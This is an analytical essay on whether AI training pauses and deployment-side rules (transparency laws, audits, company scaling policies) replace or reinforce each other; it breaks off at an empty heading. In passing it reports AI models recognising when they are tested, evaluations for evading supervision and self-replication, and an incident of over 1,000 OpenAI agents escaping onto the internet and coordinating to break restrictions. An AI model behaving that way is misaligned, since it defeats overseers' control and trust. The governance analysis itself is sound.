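# Training pauses and deployment-side AI rules: do they replace or reinforce each other?

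## What the two tools are and what it means for one to replace the other

Governments and companies have two broad ways to limit the risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. One is a training pause, in which developers stop training models above some level of computation or capability, for a set time or until they meet stated conditions. A pause is binding if a law or an enforceable agreement imposes it. The other is a deployment-side rule, which leaves developers free to train models but sets duties for releasing a model, using it or informing others about it. Such rules include transparency duties (legal duties to publish or report safety plans, test results or incidents) and release delays, which keep a finished model from the public for a time. They also include audits, in which an outside body assesses whether a developer follows its safety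 plan or whether its risks are acceptable.

The public argument over pauses took shape in March 2023 with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that eventually gathered 31,810 signatures. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Alongside the pause, they called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm, and a system of auditing and certification, among other measures. During the six months, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit.

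*Pause For Thought*, an essay on a 2023 debate among people who already thought AI dangerous, reports that no participant argued for a six-month pause. Critics said that companies would need more than six months to prepare their next large training run anyway, and that chips would keep improving in the meantime, so progress would come in one jump when the pause ended. Participants preferred other designs. A "surgical" pause would start just before dangerous systems arrived and last no longer than the leading developers' head start. David Manheim's "regulatory" pause would last until an agency resembling the US Food and Drug Administration could examine new frontier models, at which point rules would replace the pause, as intended. Matthew Barnett doubted that such pauses could be relied on to end, since several moratoria that began as temporary became permanent.

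By December 2026 both tools had organised backers in Washington. In the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Phil Aroneanu, who runs a campaign for a halt to all frontier development, argued that a pause would give a slow Congress time to write good law. Nat Purser, of an institute that wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, said that state laws were adding to the pressure for federal ones. Whether such rules also make a halt in training more or less likely is a separate and harder question.

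### Where each tool acts in the life of a model

A developer creates a frontier model through a training run, a very large computation over text and other data, and then adjusts the model's behaviour with further training. During and after training, staff and sometimes outsiders test whether the model can, for instance, help with a cyberattack or evade supervision. The developer often then uses the model in-house before releasing it as a paid service or a download. After release, others build the model into products or adapt it.

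| Stage | Training pause | Transparency duty | Release delay | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Stops it above the threshold | Can make the developer disclose its safety plan | No direct effect | Can check whether the developer follows its plan |
| Testing | Leaves existing models open to study | Brings results to regulators or the public | Gives more time for it | Can review or repeat the tests |
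| Internal use | Leaves existing models in use, unless the text covers them | Can require reports to a regulator | No effect | Can cover it, if auditors have access |
| Release | Leaves finished models free to go out, unless the text covers them | Usually requires a public report | Postpones it | Can serve as a condition of it |
| Use by others | No effect on models already released | Can require incident reports | Postpones it | Can check safeguards in service |

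A release delay is weakest against internal use. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, call internal use "upstream" of release, because a company that uses its best model to write code, design experiments and launch training runs is shaping the models it will release later. In-house versions often comply with requests that the public versions would refuse, and outsiders get none of the usual information about them, such as user reports or press coverage. A developer could withhold a model from the public for a year while using it to build a successor. A training pause would at least stop the successor's training.

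However, the two kinds of tool overlap, because transparency duties and audits can apply before release. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so developers must publish the reports these laws require at release. But Kwon and Casper show that both laws also require large developers to address the risks of internal use in their safety frameworks, review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" in-house, and send regulators confidential quarterly summaries. Neither law defines "extensively". In the European Union, signatories of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to assessing the most serious risks throughout a model's life, but they have to provide the detailed report only when they place the model on the market.

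In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that reports on internal models under all three regimes cover capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. The legal wording allows for such reports, since "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release in most of the texts that *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines.

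Pauses can also restrict deployment. A bill before the House of Representatives would bar developers from deploying unreleased systems as well as from training new ones, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. A workable test is whether a developer that fully complies with a rule may keep training larger models. If it may, the rule is deployment-side, no matter how early in a model's life the reporting begins.

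Training is also hard to define. Many proposals rely on a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list difficulties in measuring that amount: whether to count the computation that generates synthetic training data, whether a run that fails and restarts counts twice, and how to treat a model that keeps learning after deployment. They also point to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold in a California bill of the same year. A pause with a similar threshold would have allowed its training. Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate the developer as a whole, including how it trains, tests, secures and deploys its models. Such regulation could include a training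 pause, deployment rules, or both.

### Three different questions

A person who asks whether audits can replace a pause may be asking about function, politics or law.

Whether one tool can do the other's work depends partly on where the danger arises. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that deception and misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend) take hold during training, and that users can do little to detect them afterwards. If they are right, rules that bind only users cannot replace control over training. Nor can a pause on new training replace rules on use, since it does nothing about the misuse of models already in circulation.

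Rules at a single stage can also change behaviour at another. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled a creator that builds a general-purpose system to some level of safety and a specialist that then adapts it and may make it safer. The two share the revenue, which rises with the final level of safety. Some easy numbers show the mechanism:

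- Each firm earns 2 for every unit of final safety and pays the square of the amount that it contributes. With no rules, each contributes 1 unit, and final safety is 2. The creator's profit is 4 minus 1, or 3.
- A regulator now requires the specialist alone to reach 1.7. If the creator contributes nothing, the specialist has to supply all 1.7 units. It still makes a small profit (3.4 minus 2.89), so it stays in the market.
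- The creator now earns 3.4 at no cost, which beats 3. It stops contributing, and safety falls from 2 to 1.7.

The example fixes the revenue split, whereas Laufer and colleagues mostly let the firms bargain over it, but they found the same effect across a wide range of settings. They also found that suitable minimum standards for both firms raise safety above the unregulated level. The model includes no training pause or catastrophe, so we can't use it to rank the two tools, but it gives a reason to doubt that a weak rule late in the chain is always better than no rule.

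The political question is whether adopting one tool changes the chance that a government or an industry adopts the other. Its answer can differ from the answer to the functional question. A law that makes companies publish safety plans may be a poor functional replacement for a pause and still reduce the pressure on legislators to consider one.

The legal question is whether one statute blocks the other or provides the means to carry it out. Federal law can block state law on the same matter through preemption, so a federal transparency act with a broad preemption clause might void a state's pause as well as its reporting rules. A single law can also contain both deployment rules and the means to pause development. The FRONTIER Act, a bill, would combine audits and incident reports with an emergency power to suspend a model's development, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects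 For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

The word "substitution" also covers two different cases, because deployment rules can make a pause less likely with or without reducing the need for it. Compulsory audits might lead developers to fix the faults that made a model dangerous, so that support for a pause fades along with the need. But support could also fade if the audits fix nothing and legislators take their existence as proof that somebody is in charge. The voting record would look the same in both cases, and only independent evidence about the risk could distinguish them.

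Supporters and opponents of a pause also disagree here. Nora Belrose, who argued in the 2023 debate that a pause would backfire, thought efforts to make models behave as intended were going fairly well. Manheim left the exchange convinced that most of the disagreement was about predictions and little of it about values. Someone who shares Belrose's forecast can welcome a decline in support for a pause, while someone more pessimistic would call the same decline a disaster.

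### The proposed routes

*How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* (Michael Dickens, 2026) is the fullest recent attempt to list the political effects. Dickens wants an international ban on superintelligent AI until somebody can prove it safe, and he asks how much lighter rules would help in the meantime. He lists four ways such rules could lead towards a pause.

If companies must publish safety tests and the law protects whistleblowers, alarming behaviour by AI models is more likely to come to light while there is time to react. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who take no position on a pause, also think producing evidence is perhaps the main task of regulation for now. Dickens cautions that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and that a serious incident may go undetected or come too late. The published reports can also lack detail. Kwon and Casper note that the California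 and New York laws require summaries of internal risk assessments but not the underlying data, and give regulators no independent way to check them.

A pause needs a regulator with staff and powers to run it. Dickens suggests that a standards body created for modest purposes could settle in advance who will oversee developers when stricter rules arrive.

Voting for one AI law may shift norms among politicians, so that they find the next, stronger one less strange. Dickens limits this point to politicians because he thinks the public already favours strong regulation.

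**Means of verification.** Enforcing a halt requires knowing who can train a frontier model. Registers of developers, hardware monitoring and advance notice of large training runs would all help. Dickens does not see what notice of training runs achieves by itself, but he grants that any limit on training requires it.

Four other routes lead away from a pause.

**Reassurance.** Dickens calls this regulation fatigue: with rules in place, people ask why they need more.

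Campaigners who spend time on a weak bill have less time for a strong one. Dickens thinks this effect is real but often small. An organisation that publicly endorses SB 53 diverts no effort from a stronger bill, because none was competing with it, but the endorsement may confuse people who thought the organisation wanted a global halt.

Preemption is the clearest form of legal displacement. The Associated Press reported in December 2026 that lawmakers still disagreed on whether federal AI rules should override state rules.

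One form of substitution is industry offering a weak measure to avoid a stronger one. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han and Lenaerts, 2021) models a respectable version of this idea mathematically, as an AI race. In the model, letting developers choose whether to enter binding safety agreements produced good outcomes for society without general regulation. This result depends on sanctions against developers who break their pledges. The accord that the heads of leading AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 has no such sanctions and relies largely on voluntary internal and external auditing. It would count as substitution only if legislators held back because of it, and two months later several new AI bills were circulating in Congress.

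Dickens does not claim to know which set of routes is stronger. He briefly reviewed the research, including a meta-analysis of "foot-in-the-door" experiments, which test whether small requests make people readier to grant large ones, and found mixed results. He could think of some weak regulations that were followed by strong ones and others that were not. Such examples are hard to use as evidence because, as he pointed out, the weak rules may have caused the strong ones, or a change in public attitudes may have caused both.

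### How alarm can imitate reinforcement

A made-up example of 1,000 cases, each a country in a given period, shows how large the error can be. Public alarm about AI is high in half of the cases. Deployment-side rules pass in 80% of high-alarm cases and 20% of low-alarm cases. A pause passes in 30% of high-alarm cases and 2% of low-alarm cases, and the rules have no effect on whether it passes.

| Alarm | Rules | Cases | Pauses | Share with a pause |
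|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| High | No | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Low | Yes | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| Low | No | 400 | 8 | 2% |
| All | Yes | 500 | 122 | 24.4% |
| All | No | 500 | 38 | 7.6% |

In the last two rows, a pause is more than three times as common where rules exist, but the rules did not cause this difference. Four-fifths of the cases with rules are high-alarm cases, compared with one-fifth of the cases without, and alarm accounts for the whole difference. Because of this confounding, an observer who sees only those two rows may wrongly conclude that rules make pauses more likely.

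The same arithmetic can hide real substitution. If the rules halve the chance of a pause, to 15% under high alarm and 1% under low alarm, a pause follows in 12.2% of cases with rules and, as before, 7.6% of cases without. The rules still look helpful in the raw comparison, even though they halve the chance of a pause at either level of alarm.

Some evidence suggests that alarm works this way for AI. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023 and found that people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support both slowing its development and banning advanced systems. The survey therefore covers restrictive measures better than mild ones such as transparency duties. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a seven-country study, partly fills this gap by finding that people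 who perceive high risk are more supportive of AI regulation in general. Both studies compare individuals rather than following a legislature over time.

Alarm about AI is high in the United States. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported in October on an Associated Press-NORC poll in which 64% of adults said that AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But this alarm does not translate into equal support for each tool. In a September survey reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, respondents leaned towards restriction and slower development, but very few wanted AI stopped completely.

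The events of that month show how hard it can be to separate the causes. On 15 September, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. Eight days later, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development. The order of events alone cannot show that the first push helped the second, because the same panic could have helped both. Purser's explanation of her optimism presents the same difficulty, because she credited the states' new laws and a more engaged public without separating their effects.

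Comparing cases with similar levels of alarm would remove much of the distortion, but there are few real cases, and nobody measured alarm the same way across them. It is often more useful to look at what people did with a rule once it was in place: whether officials used a mandatory report to argue for a halt, whether a regulator's existing powers made a halt enforceable, or whether opponents cited the existing law as their reason for voting no.

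## Company promises to pause under stated conditions, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023, six months after the open letter, Anthropic (2023), which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company pledged to pause scaling (making models more capable), delay new releases, or both, whenever its ability to build models outpaced its ability to keep them safe. In *Responsible Capability Scaling* (2023), a statement to the British government, Anthropic called this pledge perhaps the most notable part of the policy and said it wanted all frontier developers to adopt such policies.

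The pledge was to pause training once a stated condition was met. No outside body could enforce it, so it was not binding. But it combined a training pause with deployment rules in one document, because the same test result could delay training, release or both.

### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for American laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2, which covered models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. A model would reach level 3 if it could raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, such as a biological attack, substantially above what search engines and textbooks already allow. It would also reach level 3 if it could succeed at half of a set of tasks that Anthropic took as early signs of an ability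 to copy itself and survive unaided. Both conditions included abilities that a model could gain through further work costing less than 1% of its training.

The procedure for a level-2 model ran as follows:

1. Anthropic tests the model for level-3 abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better methods), and also every three months.
2. If the model triggers a test, staff check whether the level-3 safeguards are ready. Training may continue only if hackers and terrorists are unlikely to be able to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and if even a state would find the theft expensive. Release and in-house use also require that leading experts have tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from the model.
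3. If the security is missing, training pauses while staff work out whether the test was too cautious.
4. If it was, they write better tests and resume. If the model really is close to level 3, training stays paused until the security is in place. If the model has already passed level 3, Anthropic locks away the weights and considers deleting them.

The tests had to give early warning because a model can become more dangerous between one test and the next. Anthropic therefore aimed for a sixfold safety margin. If a model would become dangerous at 60 units of effective compute, the test should trigger at 10. With a fourfold gap between tests, a model that passes at 9 is next tested at 36, and the test triggers well before 60. With a tenfold gap, the next test would come at 90, which is too late. Anthropic admitted a year later that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish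 this margin, and that its methods could not predict the margin with confidence.

Anthropic ran the tests, judged the results and could change the rules. Amendments needed board approval, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company describes as independent. The policy also allowed Anthropic to loosen the rules substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic had not yet defined level 4, though it promised to do so before training a level-3 model. A participant in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023), an online dialogue, said the policy was in effect an IOU on the most important questions.

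### Opposite predictions about governments

Some supporters and critics of the policy agreed that advanced AI was dangerous and that voluntary promises could not contain it, but disagreed about whether such promises would help bring about binding rules.

Paul Christiano, in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), predicted that companies' voluntary policies would help regulation. He had developed the idea of responsible scaling policies with ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities. He argued that a published policy gives critics something definite to attack and gives regulators information about existing practice, which they can use to justify a rule. Companies would also develop the procedures and experience that many kinds of regulation need. In the discussions he had seen, the most likely alternative to a voluntary policy was less action.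 He added that he would have significant reservations if he thought the policies made regulation harder.

Christiano wrote that a lasting, enforced global halt, covering chip production too, would reduce risk more than company policies, but he considered it politically difficult and costly. He guessed that very good policies could still cut the risk to about a tenth. One commenter found this wild, arguing that even perfect tests would probably lead to a pause of only a few years, and forecast that a strong international treaty would lower the risk of catastrophe only from about 60% to 50%. Christiano replied that a very good policy would require a much longer pause if making AI safe proved extremely difficult. He also said he was assuming international regulation, so his estimate is little guide to what companies could achieve alone.

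In *We're not ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky wrote that the world would pause at once if it were up to him. But many people thought the dangers far-fetched, expected safety work to keep pace, or cared more about staying ahead of other countries. He thought a coalition that included all of them could agree that certain test results would justify a pause, and argue about the conditions later. Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company through her.

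Evan Hubinger's *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) proposed that companies make commitments first and that governments then turn them into hard regulation. The regulation would eventually block developers from training more powerful models until they understood those models well enough to rule out an AI takeover. Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, expected companies to accept strict conditions on models that did not exist yet, because people give up future gains more easily than present ones. He also thought governments find it easy to act when 80% of an industry has accepted a standard and the other 20% ignores it. In his view, anyone calling for a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and might as well campaign for that condition directly.

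Siméon Campos (2023), in *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong*, made the opposite forecast. Campos, who had spent months working on AI standards and studying safety rules in other dangerous industries, expected companies to lobby for a weak version of these policies by arguing that pausing was unrealistic and bad for innovation. Policymakers would struggle to tell the weak version from a strong one, because the difference lay in technical details and the companies put no numbers on the risk. Anthropic, for instance, called some dangers "unlikely" without saying whether that meant one in ten or one in a thousand. Governments would then write the weak version into law, leaving little time to correct it before the danger grew. He also objected to the name, since "responsible scaling" implies that scaling will go on.

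Campos also objected to what he called the white knight clause, an exception that lets a responsible company race ahead because irresponsible ones might get there first. He thought the clause would destroy any commitment that contained it, because every company believes it is the responsible one. He granted that Anthropic had included only a weakened form of the clause.

Karnofsky conceded that governments might treat company policies as sufficient, but he argued that the outcome depended on public demand. Where political support for strict rules was strong, he expected lawmakers to treat the industry's own standards as a minimum. Where support was weak, he thought having standards that at least included conditional pauses would be a major benefit. A commenter on Campos's essay replied that new chances to legislate would keep coming as AI grew in economic importance, and that an early law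 would make a better one easier to pass. On this view, Campos was right only if there was no time for a second law.

### What governments took from the policies

Anthropic (2026) wrote in a review of its own policy that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. California, New York and the European Union later began to require frontier developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic believes the voluntary policies helped inform these rules.

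This supports Christiano's claim that company practice can become a template for law, although Anthropic was judging its own influence. Its 2023 text suggests that officials were also shaping company policies before those policies could influence laws. The company wrote that it had designed its commitments in the spirit of policy proposals emerging in Britain, the EU and the United States. Many of its safeguards for existing models overlapped with promises that it and other companies had made to the White House that July. The alarm of 2023 may have driven both the company policies and the laws.

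According to Anthropic, governments made it a legal duty for companies to write and publish a framework. This is a transparency duty, well short of the compulsory halt in Hubinger's plan. It resembles the weak version that Campos expected to become law. Campos thought policymakers would mistake that version for adequate protection, but they may simply have passed what they could get votes for.

By early 2025, a commenter on Hubinger's essay thought the plan looked worse. He thought it unlikely that 80% of companies would adopt good policies in time, and doubted that American politics would turn those policies into lasting regulation even if they did. He suggested that such policies could be "pauses done right" only if governments imposed them, probably by international agreement. Hubinger answered that government action had always been the second step.

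A year later Anthropic reported that discussions of AI safety had gained little traction at the federal level. It blamed a political shift towards competitiveness and economic growth, which neither side had made central to its 2023 forecast. If Anthropic's explanation is right, company policies had little to do with the delay. The shift also left US federal politics in the second of Karnofsky's two situations, where support for strict rules is weak and the value of company policies lies in the pauses they contain, and so depends on companies keeping their promises to pause.

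### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic had already been loosening the policy. In October 2024 it replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold, and lengthened the three-month interval to six months. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before reaching the level below. *Obsolete*, which published *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, asked what a commitment meant if the company could walk it back without public scrutiny. A spokesperson replied that amendments followed a defined process, including board approval.

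The policy did have effects in these years. Anthropic reports that it built better filters against help with chemical and biological weapons because it needed to meet the level-3 standard, and that it switched on the level-3 safeguards in May 2025. This is the "urgency" that Christiano had hoped for, though the evidence comes from the company itself. Anthropic's account mentions no pause in training, so it is better evidence that the policy prompts safety work than that it slows training.

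On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite without the general duty to pause. Anthropic's central reason was a collective action problem: if one developer stops to improve its safeguards while the others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

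Anthropic gave further reasons in the review that accompanied the new version. It had expected that a model reaching a threshold would be a clear event that would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models appeared before such studies could finish. Some safeguards for later levels were also more than any single company could put in place. Anthropic cited a finding by RAND, a research institute, that security against the most capable states is not currently possible and will probably need help from national security agencies.

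The new version keeps two narrower conditions for delay. Both apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as models that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year. The table covers cases where Anthropic has such a model and lacks adequate safeguards for it.

| Position of rivals | 2023 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| No rival will soon have a comparable model | Pause until the safeguards are ready | Delay as needed, but only while Anthropic believes that it has a significant lead |
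| All rivals with comparable models have strong safeguards | Pause until the safeguards are ready | Delay until Anthropic matches the rivals' overall safety |
| Some rivals with comparable models have weak safeguards | Pause until the safeguards are ready, outside an extreme emergency | No duty to delay; Anthropic publishes its assessment of the risk |

The last row describes the race that critics feared from the start, where Anthropic relies on disclosure. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If its case for proceeding depends heavily on the danger that rivals pose anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. In some circumstances, outside experts must review it. In April the company added that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, so pausing, which was once required, is now optional.

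A conditional pause can also reduce the transparency it relies on. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by the research institute GovAI, reports a further justification for the change: under the old rules, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a halt, so the company had a reason not to declare it. Removing the penalty might make its reports more honest. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic judged that its newest model did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that confidence was becoming harder to reach and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, which suggests that the incentive did not stop it from disclosing risks, though its admission shows how much the threshold decision depended on judgement.

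Critics saw the revised policy as a breach of trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had abandoned several commitments, including one not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous, and asked how far the company had broken its promises. Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic and advocated the changes, had already addressed this criticism in *Responsible scaling policy v3* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but he accepted that people could easily have formed a different impression. A commenter on his post said Anthropic employees had given him that impression by telling him the policy was an explicit commitment to which he should hold the company. As late as May 2025, Anthropic described the policy on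 the first page of *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

Campos's forecast held up well on this point. The 2023 exception covered an extreme emergency and a clearly bad actor, but by 2026 ordinary commercial rivals with weaker safeguards were reason enough to continue, much as his objection to the white knight clause had implied. Karnofsky's hope for a standing consensus on conditional pauses fared badly, at least at the company that began the practice.

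The rewrite also strengthens one part of Christiano's case, that voluntary policies cannot replace regulation. Anthropic now says that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably to have third parties judge the safety arguments of all relevant frontier developers. A law that achieved this could create the situation in the table's middle row, where Anthropic still promises to delay its own work until it matches its rivals. In that case, a deployment-side rule with audits would make a company's conditional pause more credible.

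### The pledge as an argument for legislation

The 2023 dispute was over whether promises that companies kept would help or hinder binding rules. A promise that a company weakens or breaks can also help the case for such rules, by giving legislators evidence that voluntary restraint does not work.

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders's office cited the companies' pledges in support of a planned bill that would pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set rules. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the office quoted Anthropic's 2023 promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". It also quoted 2025 statements by Meta that it would "stop development" and by OpenAI that it would "halt further development" if their systems outgrew their safeguards. The office argued that the companies had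 taken no meaningful steps to back up these statements and that the bill would hold them to what they had said.

Sanders's office presented Anthropic's pledge as unkept and did not mention that the company had dropped it in February. The charge of inaction is also disputable, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some training that summer. Anthropic did so months after giving up its general commitment to pause, which shows that a company can pause without a standing pledge.

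The pledges made the bill easier to defend because Sanders could present a mandatory pause as something the companies had already accepted in principle. This is close to what Karnofsky wanted from conditional commitments, although he had hoped to win the companies' agreement, not to have legislators quote their words against them. It is much less clear that the pledges made Sanders more likely to propose a pause. The same announcement gave more space to recent incidents, above all the discovery that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had got onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. Those incidents could have prompted Sanders to propose the bill even if no company had made a pledge.

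The critics' claim that company policies delayed regulation is just as hard to establish. The strongest evidence would be lawmakers citing those policies as their reason for not acting. Anthropic's account of the stalled federal debate includes no such case, but Anthropic's own policy is at issue, and lawmakers who felt reassured may never have said so in public.

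## Transparency and audit laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

Between September 2025 and July 2026, California, New York and Illinois required the largest AI developers to have safety frameworks. The European Union's AI Act already set duties for general-purpose models. A company that obeys all four laws may still train larger models, so all four are deployment-side rules. However, some of their duties begin during training, and legislators in California and New York had first passed much stronger bills.

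### What each law requires, and when

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The statute, which the bill tracker GovBuddy reproduces in *SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later training. A developer of such models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident by helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. By the time it releases a model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments.

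New York and Illinois use the same thresholds and the same definition of catastrophic risk. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the three laws as sharing one core template.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
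| Training computation | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^25 operations |
| Duty during training | Public framework | Public framework; registration | Registration; framework from 2028 | Notice to the European Commission |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Outside checks | Developer reports how far outsiders took part in assessments | As in California | Annual compliance audit | Commission can evaluate models |
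| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York and Illinois have a registration requirement that applies directly to training. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. In New York, the developer must list its names, owners and contacts, and the fine for not filing is $1,000 a day. Registration is not a licence to train, since no official examines the training run before it starts. But a regulator enforcing a pause would at least know which companies to contact.

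SB 53 also gives company promises some legal force. A large developer has to comply with its own framework, so California's attorney general could sue if the framework said training would stop after a certain test result and the company continued. In Illinois an auditor would also have to check compliance, because the audit covers the section of the law containing the same duty. But the company could remove the promise by publishing a new framework, with a justification, within 30 days of the change, and a fine of $1 million is small for a large developer. SB 53 therefore makes a conditional pause easier to enforce, but it also gives company lawyers a reason to keep such promises out of the framework.

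### Whether the European Commission can stop training

The EU AI Act comes closer than the state laws to supervising training while it happens. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount, or of learning that it will be reached.

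If a company plans a 90-day run of 3 × 10^25 operations at a steady rate, it will cross the threshold on day 30, so day 44 is the latest possible deadline for the notice. The notice is due sooner because the company knows from its own plan that it will cross. The drafters expected this and noted in the Act's preamble that developers allocate computing power in advance.

The developer does not need permission to continue. Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission require a company to meet its obligations, reduce a serious systemic risk, restrict a model's availability on the European market, or withdraw or recall the model. The article gives the Commission no express power to halt a training run, though its lawyers might argue that reducing a risk could mean ending further training of a model already on sale. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches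 the market.

The Code of Practice goes further. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to continue developing a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. This is a conditional pause, but signing is voluntary and each company judges the risks itself.

The EU therefore receives notice of large training runs, and Dickens granted that any limit on training needs such notice. But the EU has no express power to halt a run in response.

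### What California dropped after the 2024 veto

California came closer to controlling training in August 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. Under the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the bill's full title, developers would have had several duties before starting to train a model that used more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing. They would have had to:

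- protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers;
- be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown", which included stopping the model's training;
- write a safety protocol that set out how they would test the model and when they would shut it down.

If the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, the developer could not have released it or used it in-house, except to train or evaluate it or to comply with the law. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to assess whether customers intended to train a model covered by the law, and be able to cut off their access. Annual outside audits would have begun in 2026, and the attorney general could have asked a court to order a company to stop violating the law.

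SB 1047 would have let developers start training once they met its conditions, so it was not a training pause. Its ban on dangerous uses did not cover training itself, although a general duty of reasonable care applied throughout. But the bill would have created much of what a pause would need, including a way to stop a training run and checks on who was buying enough computing power to train a frontier model.

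Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Foley & Lardner's *California Dreamin'* (2024), a law firm's account, attributes the veto to concerns about which models the bill covered. In his veto message, Newsom warned that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Critics usually make this argument against weak laws, but Newsom used it to reject a strong one.

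Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats as the milder successor to SB 1047. SB 53 has the same computation threshold and still covers only the largest models, so his stated objection to SB 1047, that it covered only those models, explains little of what changed. The new law drops the required shutdown capability, the ban on releasing dangerous models, the audits and the checks on computing customers. It adds regular confidential reports to the state on the risks of internal use.

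California's SB 53 adopts key elements of a report by a state expert group, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025), the governor's office presented the law as a way to protect the public while helping the industry grow.

### What New York dropped before its law took effect

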